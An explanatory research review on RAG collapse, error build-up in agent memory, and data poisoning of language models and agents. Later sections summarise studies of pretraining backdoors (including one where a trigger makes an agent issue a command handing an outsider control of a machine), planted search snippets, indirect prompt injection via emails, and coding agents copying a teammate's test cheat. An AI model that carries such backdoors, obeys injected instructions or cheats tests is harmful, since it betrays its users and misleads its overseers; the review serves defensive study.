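In *RAG Collapse* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when people publish a model's answers as articles and the model later retrieves them. This resembles model collapse, except that nobody retrains the model. Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations with 1,019 questions, and 79.6% of the simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time.

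Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI tools choose the products they mention. They chose questions without a single right answer. Most asked for comparisons, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and the rest asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They left out factual questions because those should get the same answer every time. The results therefore apply to an agent that recommends a replacement kettle, but not to one that checks whether a kettle has been recalled.

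Each simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from its current sources, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles. The three designs used these articles differently. In "Replace All", ten new articles replaced all the sources in every round. In "Replace One", one article replaced one original source per round. In "Search", each round added one article to a growing pool, and a search tool selected the ten most relevant passages from that pool.

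For comparison questions, a simulation counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things. For advice questions, it counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 classified every pair of answers it checked as paraphrases. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions and 57 advice questions.

| Design | Rounds | Comparisons: collapsed at start | Comparisons: collapsed at end | Advice: collapsed at start | Advice: collapsed at end |
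|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 20 | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 30 | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Search is the most realistic design because the original pages stay available and compete with the model's articles. In a larger run of this design, with 742 other comparison questions, collapse occurred 74% of the time. Most simulations with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the Replace One design, also ended in collapse.

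A single article written by the model was sometimes enough to cause collapse. In Replace One, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, when only one of the model's five to ten sources was its own article. In Replace All, where the model had written every source by then, the figure was only slightly higher, at 28.7%.

The model did not necessarily settle on the most popular answer. In a simulation about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none at the end. When Druck and Smith ran the question about Twitch streamers nine times, different names survived each time. This suggests that chance differences in early answers determine much of the outcome, just as chance determines which rare facts survive repeated training.

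Druck and Smith repeated the process without adding any of the model's own articles, and the answers did not collapse. This control run shows that the articles caused the collapse, but not why. Any page that answers the exact question clearly and completely might have a similar effect, whoever wrote it.

They therefore tested whether the model favoured its own articles, using the second round of Replace One. The model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated sources 9.4% of the time and human-written sources 7.4% of the time. Part of this gap reflects quality, since GPT-5.2 rated the model's articles as more relevant, better organised and much more direct. But among sources with top marks on all three measures, the model cited its own 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3% of the time. After adjusting for eight measures of quality, Druck and Smith estimated that being the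 model's own article added 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate and that being AI-generated added nothing.

This could be because the article agrees with what the model would conclude anyway, rather than because the model recognises its own style. The article restates an answer that the same model gave to the same question from the same sources. Druck and Smith say their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Żatuchin's re-analysis makes agreement seem more likely, because models showed no detectable preference for their own writing when every description covered the same item. A direct test would give the model an article in its own style that reaches a different conclusion.

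Collapse would probably be slower on the real web than in the simulations, which add an article based on the model's own answer in every round and no new articles from other sources. Real search tools may also filter out near-duplicates. Collapse was somewhat less likely for questions that initially produced longer and more varied answers, and in simulations where the search tool retrieved shorter passages.

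### Why agreement can mislead

Several websites that agree can still mislead an agent because they may all draw on the same source, just as repeated queries to one faulty table can return the same error.

Suppose the refund agent considers it equally likely that a certain kettle does or doesn't tend to crack from limescale. It finds five websites that each get such questions right 70% of the time, and all five state that the kettle does crack. A site is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to state this if it is true as if it is false. If the sites are independent, the agent can multiply the odds by 7/3 for each one:

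odds after five independent sources = 1 × (7/3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1

If the five sites are independent, the probability is about 98.6%. If four of them copied the fifth, the agent has only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 70% however many copies it finds. If the five sites trace back to two independent origins, the probability is about 84%.

If there is a 10% chance that all five sites share one origin and a 90% chance that they are independent, the probability that the claim is true falls from 98.6% to about 87%. This is because copies always agree, whereas five independent sites would all make the same mistake only 0.24% of the time. If the claim is false, copying is therefore a much more likely explanation for five matching pages than independent error.

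In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the top ten results could contain eight search-optimised AI articles, all based on the same ten original pages. Such articles can still be useful. If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time, a summary that follows the majority is right 78% of the time, so an agent that reads only the summary does better than one that reads only one of the sources. But an agent that has already read all three sources learns nothing new from the summary, and it will be overconfident if it counts the summary as a fourth independent source. Accuracy can therefore hold steady or rise while each answer rests on fewer independent sources.

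Removing AI-written pages would not fully solve the problem. Journalists and bloggers copied one another long before ChatGPT, and as Druck and Smith point out, a person can write an article whose substance comes from a chatbot. An AI detector that judges writing style would classify that article as human-written. To judge agreement between pages, the agent needs to know where each page got its information.

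### What live-web studies could add

Both experiments used fixed collections of pages, and it is unclear how often similar problems occur on the live web. AI-generated sources are common for some questions. Druck and Smith ran the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions through the detector GPTZero, which flagged 38.9% as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The June share was 45.8% for comparison questions but only 27.5% for advice. Allaham and Diakopoulos found just 7.3% for ChatGPT, but the two studies used different questions and detectors and treated partly AI-written pages differently. Druck and Smith could not tell which flagged pages came from ChatGPT's own earlier answers, the kind of page that caused the collapse in their simulations.

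Most live audits record which sources AI search tools cite. *User First Intelligence* (2026) lists several, including one of over 366,000 citations and another of 11,000 real queries. Counting citations can show whether a few sites dominate, but not whether AI-generated pages make answers worse or whether the cited pages have separate origins.

Researchers could measure the loss of diversity by putting the same open questions to search tools every month, counting the distinct answers and tracing the cited pages to their original sources. They could measure accuracy with questions that have known answers. A model would answer each question twice, once from the live results and once with the AI-generated pages replaced by human-written pages of similar rank. A consistent difference would show how much AI-generated pages on the real web help or harm accuracy, including pages worse than the carefully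 made summaries in the Naver experiment.

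## How do errors persist in an agent's memory and spread to other agents?

A model whose answers end up on the web may later retrieve its own writing. An agent with a memory does this by design, because it saves notes on one task and rereads them in later ones. Experiments show that a mistake in these notes can affect many later tasks, particularly if the agent keeps summarising its notes and throws away the originals. Several remedies help, but most also discard some useful experience.

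### The memory cycle

Suppose a customer asks the retailer for a refund on a cracked kettle 40 days after delivery. The returns policy allows 30 days, but a manager approves the refund because the returns phone line was out of order for two weeks. The case then passes through the refund agent's memory:

1. The agent writes a record of the case, including the manager's reason.
2. After 20 cases, a model summarises the records as short lessons. One of them is "Refund cracked kettles up to 40 days after delivery".
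3. The software stores the lessons and deletes the records to save space.
4. When another customer reports a cracked kettle, a search retrieves the lesson.
5. The agent reuses the lesson and pays a refund 38 days after delivery.
6. The agent writes a record of the new case and marks it as a success.

A mistake can enter at almost any step. The agent may misread an email, the summary may leave out a condition, the search may return a lesson about another product, or the agent may misapply a correct lesson. In this case, the summary left out the broken phone line, and deleting the records then destroyed the only text that mentioned it. The next summary will include another late refund that appears to confirm the rule.

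In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) took 400 notes that memory systems had written about long conversations and searched the earlier conversation for support. Between 17% and 21% of the notes lacked it, depending on the dataset. A note can go wrong even if each part of it is true. For example, a note might say that a user moved to Boston for a new job when the conversation established the move and the job, but not that the job was the reason for the move.

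Repeated summarizing can also exaggerate what an agent remembers about a user. In an example from *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's memory first records that a user likes mildly spicy food, then that they like spicy food, and then that they love very spicy food. The agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings.

New evidence doesn't always correct a summary. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated science lab whose summary recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the location but kept the claim about the substance. That claim remained through several more updates, became vague and finally disappeared without being corrected. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again. The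 researchers chose this run afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### When more experience makes an agent worse

Rewriting a memory can damage it even when all the experience behind it is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, GPT-5.4 started with 19 abstract puzzles that it had solved without a memory. It then wrote lessons from correct solutions to the same puzzles, and revised the lessons after each solution. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

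Because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, some decline was likely by chance. A larger test of 33 puzzles, averaged over ten runs, gives a better estimate. Accuracy was 58.5% without a memory and 38.5% with a memory that the model had rewritten for ten rounds.

The decline still occurred when the researchers let four stronger models inspect, revise and delete their own notes while working through 400 steps of puzzles.

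| Model | Accuracy without a memory | Best accuracy with a memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Choosing the best point afterwards somewhat exaggerates the fall. Even so, two of the four models ended up doing worse than without a memory, and only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better.

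The researchers then changed what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. It scored 43.2% when it could rewrite earlier lessons, and 70.0% when it could only add new lessons without seeing the old ones. It did best, at 76.6%, when it kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons. Most of the damage therefore came from building new lessons on old ones, though summarizing the solutions even once also lowered the score.

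### Agents imitate their past cases

Keeping original records has its own risk, because agents tend to copy them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified types of attack in network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past cases to use as examples.

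Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved case, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with that case. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but if that output was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may save it as a new case.

They compared several rules for what to store and delete:

| What the agent kept | Patient records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
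|---|---|---|---|
| Only its 100 to 180 starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, minus cases that the model judged unhelpful later | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| New cases that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus cases that led to poor results later | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

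Two of the agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third performed almost the same. To confirm that stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, the gap between its performance with the original paths and with the corrected ones also grew over time, as expected if errors build up.

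The last two rows show what is possible with a reliable check, but most organisations can't expect the same results. The paper calls this check human evaluation, but the researchers simulated it by comparing each output with the known answer. The retailer rarely has a known answer for a refund. Approval by a language model is more realistic, but its results were mixed. It nearly doubled accuracy on patient records compared with the starting examples, but left the driving agent below its starting level. Using the same model to decide what to delete lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points.

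Xiong and colleagues found similar copying with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but these models and GPT-4o-mini are all old, and newer models may copy less.

### Errors that return after deletion

Suppose staff delete the 40-day lesson from the refund agent's memory after the agent has paid 20 late refunds and kept a record of each. A later summary of those records may reproduce the same rule, even though the original lesson is gone.

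Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They distinguish it from error propagation, in which the agent retrieves and reuses the original faulty note. Deleting the note prevents its reuse but does not correct the records of what the agent did while following it.

Whether the error lasts depends on how quickly someone notices it. As an invented example, suppose each faulty rule shapes 20 case records before staff delete it, and one in 40 of those records leads to a new copy of the rule. Each rule then produces half a new copy on average, and the error dies out after about two rules in total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …). If staff take three times as long to delete each rule, it produces 1.5 new copies, and the error spreads faster than they can remove it. Wang and colleagues stress that such growth is not inevitable.

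One remedy is for the agent to keep only records of past attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or writes guidance from them, which it discards after the task. It chooses which kind of guidance to write, if any, using a simple rule based on what worked for similar tasks.

The experiment tested three open-weight models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of learning and then attempted new tasks. Agents with temporary guidance succeeded 59.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that only retrieved past records, 49.0% for agents that stored rules, and 49.3% for agents that stored both. Agents with temporary guidance also made the fewest model calls on average, partly because they often skipped writing the guidance.

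A narrower comparison isolates the effect of storing the guidance by having agents write it in the same way, then either discard it or keep it for later. In all four settings tested, success rates were higher when agents discarded the guidance, by 3.3, 6.7, 12.3 and 28.0 percentage points. The two largest gains were for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three models in the main test.

This is good evidence against storing rules in these settings, but weaker evidence that errors are reproduced, because old rules could do harm just by being irrelevant to the new task. The direct evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which doesn't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones. Errors can also return under the remedy, since a record of a bad decision can still lead to bad guidance in the next round.

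### Tracing a wrong answer to a stored record

When an agent uses a stored note to reach a wrong answer, the note can make that answer look well supported. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemDoctor* on assistants that remember conversations containing text and images. In each of 133 trials, they changed a stored fact to a plausible wrong value. In a control version of each trial, they only reordered the sentences of the same record.

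The assistant answered wrongly in 45% of the trials with a changed fact and 2% of the controls, a difference of 43 points. In 97% of those wrong answers, it quoted the altered record as evidence. The difference was 68 points when nothing else in memory contained the right fact, but only 10 points when another record or image did. As with web pages, a second record helps only if it has a separate origin.

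Removing a fact did less harm than changing it, by 25 points, possibly because a missing fact can prompt the assistant to look elsewhere or admit that it doesn't know, while a wrong one gives it no reason to do either.

An agent can fail even when its notes are correct. Jiang and colleagues also examined 467 ordinary failures of an assistant that used a small model, and traced 394 of them to the stage where they began. Of these, 34% began when the assistant retrieved notes, 18% when it wrote them and 10% when it updated them. In the other 38%, the model had the right evidence but still answered wrongly.

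A user's reaction can also make an error persist. If the retailer's agent wrongly tells a customer that a kettle has a two-year guarantee, the customer may ask how to claim under it, which brings the error back into the conversation. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated this route from the route through memory in 144 constructed conversations. Errors that entered through memory lasted longer. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the user's later questions removed 27.5%, and repairing both removed 98.3%.

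Some errors disappeared from the assistant's normal replies, but a direct question about the same fact could still bring them out. Checking a sample of ordinary conversations would miss these errors. The study used models with only 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

### Outdated memories

A correct note can also become wrong when the world changes. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests how personal assistants handle such changes. It simulates conversations with ten invented users over a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarterly version, the average user's history contains 1,171 memory operations, and 37% of them change or delete an earlier fact.

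The researchers examined 25 wrong recommendations by the memory agent that did best at recommending. In 16 of them, the agent had relied on outdated information. For example, a user moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent recommended a historical biography. But when the task was to recall facts or reason about them, the agents usually failed because they retrieved only some of the relevant notes.

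Memory agents relied more on outdated facts as their history grew longer. Uddin and colleagues scored each agent out of 300 across the three kinds of task, then deducted points for using outdated facts. The average deduction for memory agents rose from 18.2 points with a week of history to 29.5 with three months. These agents all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so newer models might do better.

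Favouring recent notes, as many systems do, doesn't always solve the problem, because the newest note may no longer be valid. Suppose that from 1 December to 31 January the retailer extends its returns period to 60 days, and the refund agent saves a note about this on 10 December. On 1 February, that note may still be the newest one about returns, but it is now wrong and an older note is correct again.

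*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) borrows a solution from database theory, which is to store two periods with each fact. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, here 1 December to 31 January, and it lets the agent stop applying the longer period on 1 February. Transaction time is when the memory contained the fact, here from 10 December, and it lets staff work out why the agent refused a claim on 5 December. A simpler option for a policy is to keep it out of memory and have the agent look up the current version each time.

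### When one agent's output becomes another's source

An error can spread when agents share a memory or pass work to one another, as when the refund agent marked an order "refused, out of time" and the complaints agent treated this as a fact. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains how such an error can reach a whole group. Agents build on one another's output, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and the agents then store the unchecked claim for later use.

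An error can shrink, persist or grow as it passes from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) allows for all three outcomes in its model of a chain where each agent sees everything the earlier ones wrote. A later agent may notice a contradiction and correct it. The danger is greater once a group settles on the error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls this false consensus, meaning that acceptance of a false claim stays above a set level for several rounds.

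Several agents can agree and still be wrong, just as several websites can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to make the same errors, and that agents also shift towards what seems to be the majority view. A vote among three such agents on whether to pay a refund may be no more reliable than one agent's decision.

Errors can also leave the organisation and come back. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how an invented claim can pass from messages into an agent's private memory, and then into an article that other agents find by searching. The study covers deliberately planted claims, but an honest mistake could spread the same way. Deleting the claim from the first agent's memory would not remove it from the article or from the other agents' notes.

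Agents copy one another's behavior as well as one another's factual errors. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. Cheating mostly did not carry over to a new task when a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes.

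### What the remedies cost

An organisation can have a model check notes before the agent stores them, but models are often poor judges of notes written by models. Liu and Zhao had three open-weight models decide whether to admit 391 notes, 313 supported by the conversation and 78 unsupported. The models admitted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported notes. With the most detailed check, one of them, a Qwen3 model, rejected about 18 unsupported notes and 29 supported ones, so the share of unsupported notes in memory fell only from 20% to 17%.

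Showing the checker more evidence can reduce these losses. Some valid notes cited only part of the conversation that supported them. A Gemma 4 model kept 58.0% of these notes when it saw only the cited passages, and 95.5% when it also saw other relevant ones. But the extra evidence made two of the three models more likely to accept unsupported notes.

Checking results works better than checking wording if someone knows the right result, but a strict check discards every failure. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the patient-record agent kept only about 900 of roughly 2,400 new cases. Some of the rejected cases could have served as warnings, which is how Wang and colleagues' system uses failed attempts.

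Expiry dates suit facts with a known end, but any date is a guess for a preference that changes without notice. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, includes rules for estimating how long a fact will hold. A fact with a stated duration, such as "for 6 weeks", gets an exact expiry date, an urgent deadline gets an early one, and a move to a new city gets one far in the future. The agent forgets a true fact if the date is too early and keeps using an outdated one if the date is too late.

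Replacing an old value when a new one arrives means the agent doesn't have to guess which is current. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary retrieval returned both the old and current values and could not distinguish them. Explicit replacement cut errors from outdated facts to about zero. The tests included software settings and version numbers, where it is usually clear which value a new one replaces. Replacement is riskier when the new value is wrong or applies to only one case, because the agent then loses a correct fact.

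Deleting notes that an agent seldom uses appears to have little effect on its average score. For the three agents that Xiong and colleagues tested, it removed 60% to 85% of the stored cases and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. However, an average score barely reflects rare cases. A note about a kettle recall that the agent needs once a year would be among the first deleted, just as repeated training loses rare facts first.

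Links to the original evidence avoid most of these losses, because the agent can keep a doubtful lesson and check it when it matters. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a full record of the attempt it came from. The agent is instructed to consult the record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without a memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons linked to their records.

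The links also reduced the agent's failure rate on tasks it could already do, from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5%. It failed 9.7% of these tasks when it tried again without a memory, so the lessons did more good than harm on these tasks even without links. A lesson with a link can still be false, and the agent has to decide to follow the link. In the three text-based simulations, it opened the linked material in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones.

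Links work only if the originals still exist. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends keeping complete records alongside any summaries, and the experiments on rewriting and temporary guidance support this. Complete records need more space and take longer to search. They also hold more personal data than a short lesson, and the law may limit how long the retailer can keep them.

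## How little planted data can change what an agent does?

Someone who plants data chooses both the target and the wording, unlike a clerk who mistypes a delivery date. In experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a hidden behaviour, and one sentence added to a discussion page changed many of the reports that research agents wrote. The 250-document experiments tested a harmless behaviour in models far smaller than the leading ones, and later studies disagree about how well planted behaviour survives the rest of training.

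### Why quality checks miss planted text

Quality filters mostly look for poor text, such as garbled sentences or repetition, but planted text can be fluent, relevant and mostly accurate. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, compared 300 search snippets that contained a planted promotional sentence with 300 ordinary ones. The planted snippets were slightly more fluent on three measures of how predictable the wording is. A filter that discards awkward text would therefore tend to remove ordinary snippets and keep the planted ones.

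Filters for training data have a similar weakness. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. They worked on saved copies of pages, so nothing went onto the live web. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters:

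0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13% of all pages

This estimate is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, but it may be too high because some sites with comments block automated posting. The filters rejected most documents with planted comments, but they also rejected most documents with ordinary comments, passing only 7.2% of them. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two pass rates.

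Even a person who read every planted example might find nothing wrong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German, and none from anyone else.

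They suggest that contrast causes this. In the first 5,000 lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German, and the model mostly links German to the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own could therefore find it harmless, then create the problem by mixing it with clean data. The experiments used small models and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), so it is unclear how often this would happen in pretraining.

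### The 250-document experiment

The best-known result on planted training data comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to teach a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models wrote gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally.

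The attack did not work reliably with 100 planted documents, but it did with 250 at every model size. Larger models train on more text, so those 250 documents fell from 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 planted documents. The additional clean data did not protect the larger models, perhaps because they also need fewer examples to learn from.

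The researchers found the same pattern when they planted examples of a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But outsiders usually can't add examples to fine-tuning data, since developers tend to choose it privately.

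The pretraining result is narrower than it may seem from the headline number. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant behaviours such as bypassing safety rules. The models were also far smaller than the leading models, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that made the model switch languages weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

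### Harmful actions and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether text planted in pretraining data can make an agent act harmfully. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text that included planted documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted documents linked a trigger to a command that would give an outsider control of the user's machine.

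The backdoor survived when planted text made up 0.1% of the training data. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller agents. When the trigger was one that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, the largest agent issued the command for 10.5% of prompts.

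Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. A result of 92.7% could occur even if each attempt had only an 8% chance of producing it. The 0.1% of the training data was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 planted documents, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the second kind of trigger. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't apply to this harmful action, at least in models of this size.

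Other studies found that later training removes much more of the planted effect. Graf and colleagues planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 0.1% of the training data, these claims raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After further training on clean instructions, the versions with and without the planted claims differed by only 2.6 percentage points. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the gap was still 7.4 points. Larger models lost more of the planted effect, whereas in the experiment by Hu and colleagues they kept more. The two studies planted different behaviours, used different later training and measured success differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

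Results also conflict for preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people rated better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. In the agents, preference training barely reduced the backdoor's success rate, from 92.0% to 91.3%. Both teams used ratings from the same collection, which reward harmless answers. The first backdoor overrode the model's refusals, so training on these ratings directly countered it, but the ratings probably contained little about running commands. If this explanation is right, later training removes a planted behaviour only when it happens to cover that behaviour.

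### Planted posts in search results

Planting text for an agent to retrieve is easier than planting it in training data, because the text doesn't have to survive training. Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and cancelling a broadband contract, to three open systems. Pages that ordinary users can add to, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had at least one such page that appeared for two or more questions.

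The researchers then intercepted the search results and edited the snippet from one of these pages, adding a short sentence recommending a product or business they had invented. They posted nothing on the real sites.

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered snippet | Reports that mentioned the invention, if retrieved | Reports that mentioned it, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
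| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's widely quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column, which covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered snippet. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the fabrication.

Other sources did little to stop this, even though the planted words made up at most about 3% of the text the agents retrieved. But in the Naver experiment, misleading pages rarely affected answers. One likely reason is that those pages gave wrong answers to questions that other pages answered correctly. No web page states that an invented restaurant doesn't exist, so an agent can add it to a list of real ones without finding a conflict.

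The risk also varied by topic. The agents readily recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in their reports but were less likely to recommend an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, they never retrieved the target page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the search results. In a later test with 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, one system recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

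All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Testing commercial products would have required posting false claims online, so the researchers only counted those products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so exposure to planted data probably differs a lot between products.

Blocking such pages would stop this attack. Zhang and colleagues write that blocking makes reports worse, but the scores they measured fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale doesn't capture what is lost, such as first-hand experience of a product. The refund agent would lose little from blocking, because it rarely needs strangers' opinions.

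Companies already try to influence AI answers in this way. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers were posting text there for chatbots to find. The ban also shuts out people with honest questions. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang says moderators can't easily tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one, and a Reddit spokesperson responds that the company has long experience removing fake accounts and manipulated content. Nobody has measured how long planted posts like those in the experiment would stay up.

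### When an agent obeys its data

The planted sentences in that experiment were claims, but planted text can also be a command. In an indirect prompt injection, someone puts an instruction into a web page, email or other data source, and the agent obeys it as if it came from its user. This works because the user's request and the retrieved data reach the model as text in the same context, and the model can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. A customer's email to the refund agent might describe a cracked kettle and also contain a line telling the agent to skip the usual checks. Such an instruction changes what the agent tries to do, rather than what it believes about the kettle. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that site owners and contributors, as well as outside attackers, can embed these instructions. *Google Workspace’s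 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Most attempts on the public web seem crude so far. Google searched Common Crawl for known kinds of injected instruction and reports that most simple matches were harmless, such as security articles that quote examples. The rest were mostly pranks and experiments, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but a percentage rise doesn't show how common they are. The scan covered two to three billion pages a month but left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It also could not cover private emails and documents, which matter more to the refund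 agent.

### Is the danger overstated?

Planted training data is probably less dangerous than you might conclude from the figure of 250 documents. An attacker has to get documents past filters into a training set they can't see, and later training may weaken the effect. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

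However, inspection can miss planted data. The number lists contained no visible sign of German. The poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and without the trigger they issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, advises organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content.

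Low attack success rates also matter more when an agent can act. If the refund agent follows an injected instruction in one email out of 200, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails can expect about five refunds and loses almost nothing on the other 995.

For an organisation that uses agents, planted web pages and emails are a more immediate concern than planted pretraining data. Planting them requires no access to training, and companies are already planting posts in forums. The evidence that planted pretraining data can cause harmful actions comes from small models, and high success rates required very large numbers of documents. Only the model's developer can do much about pretraining data.

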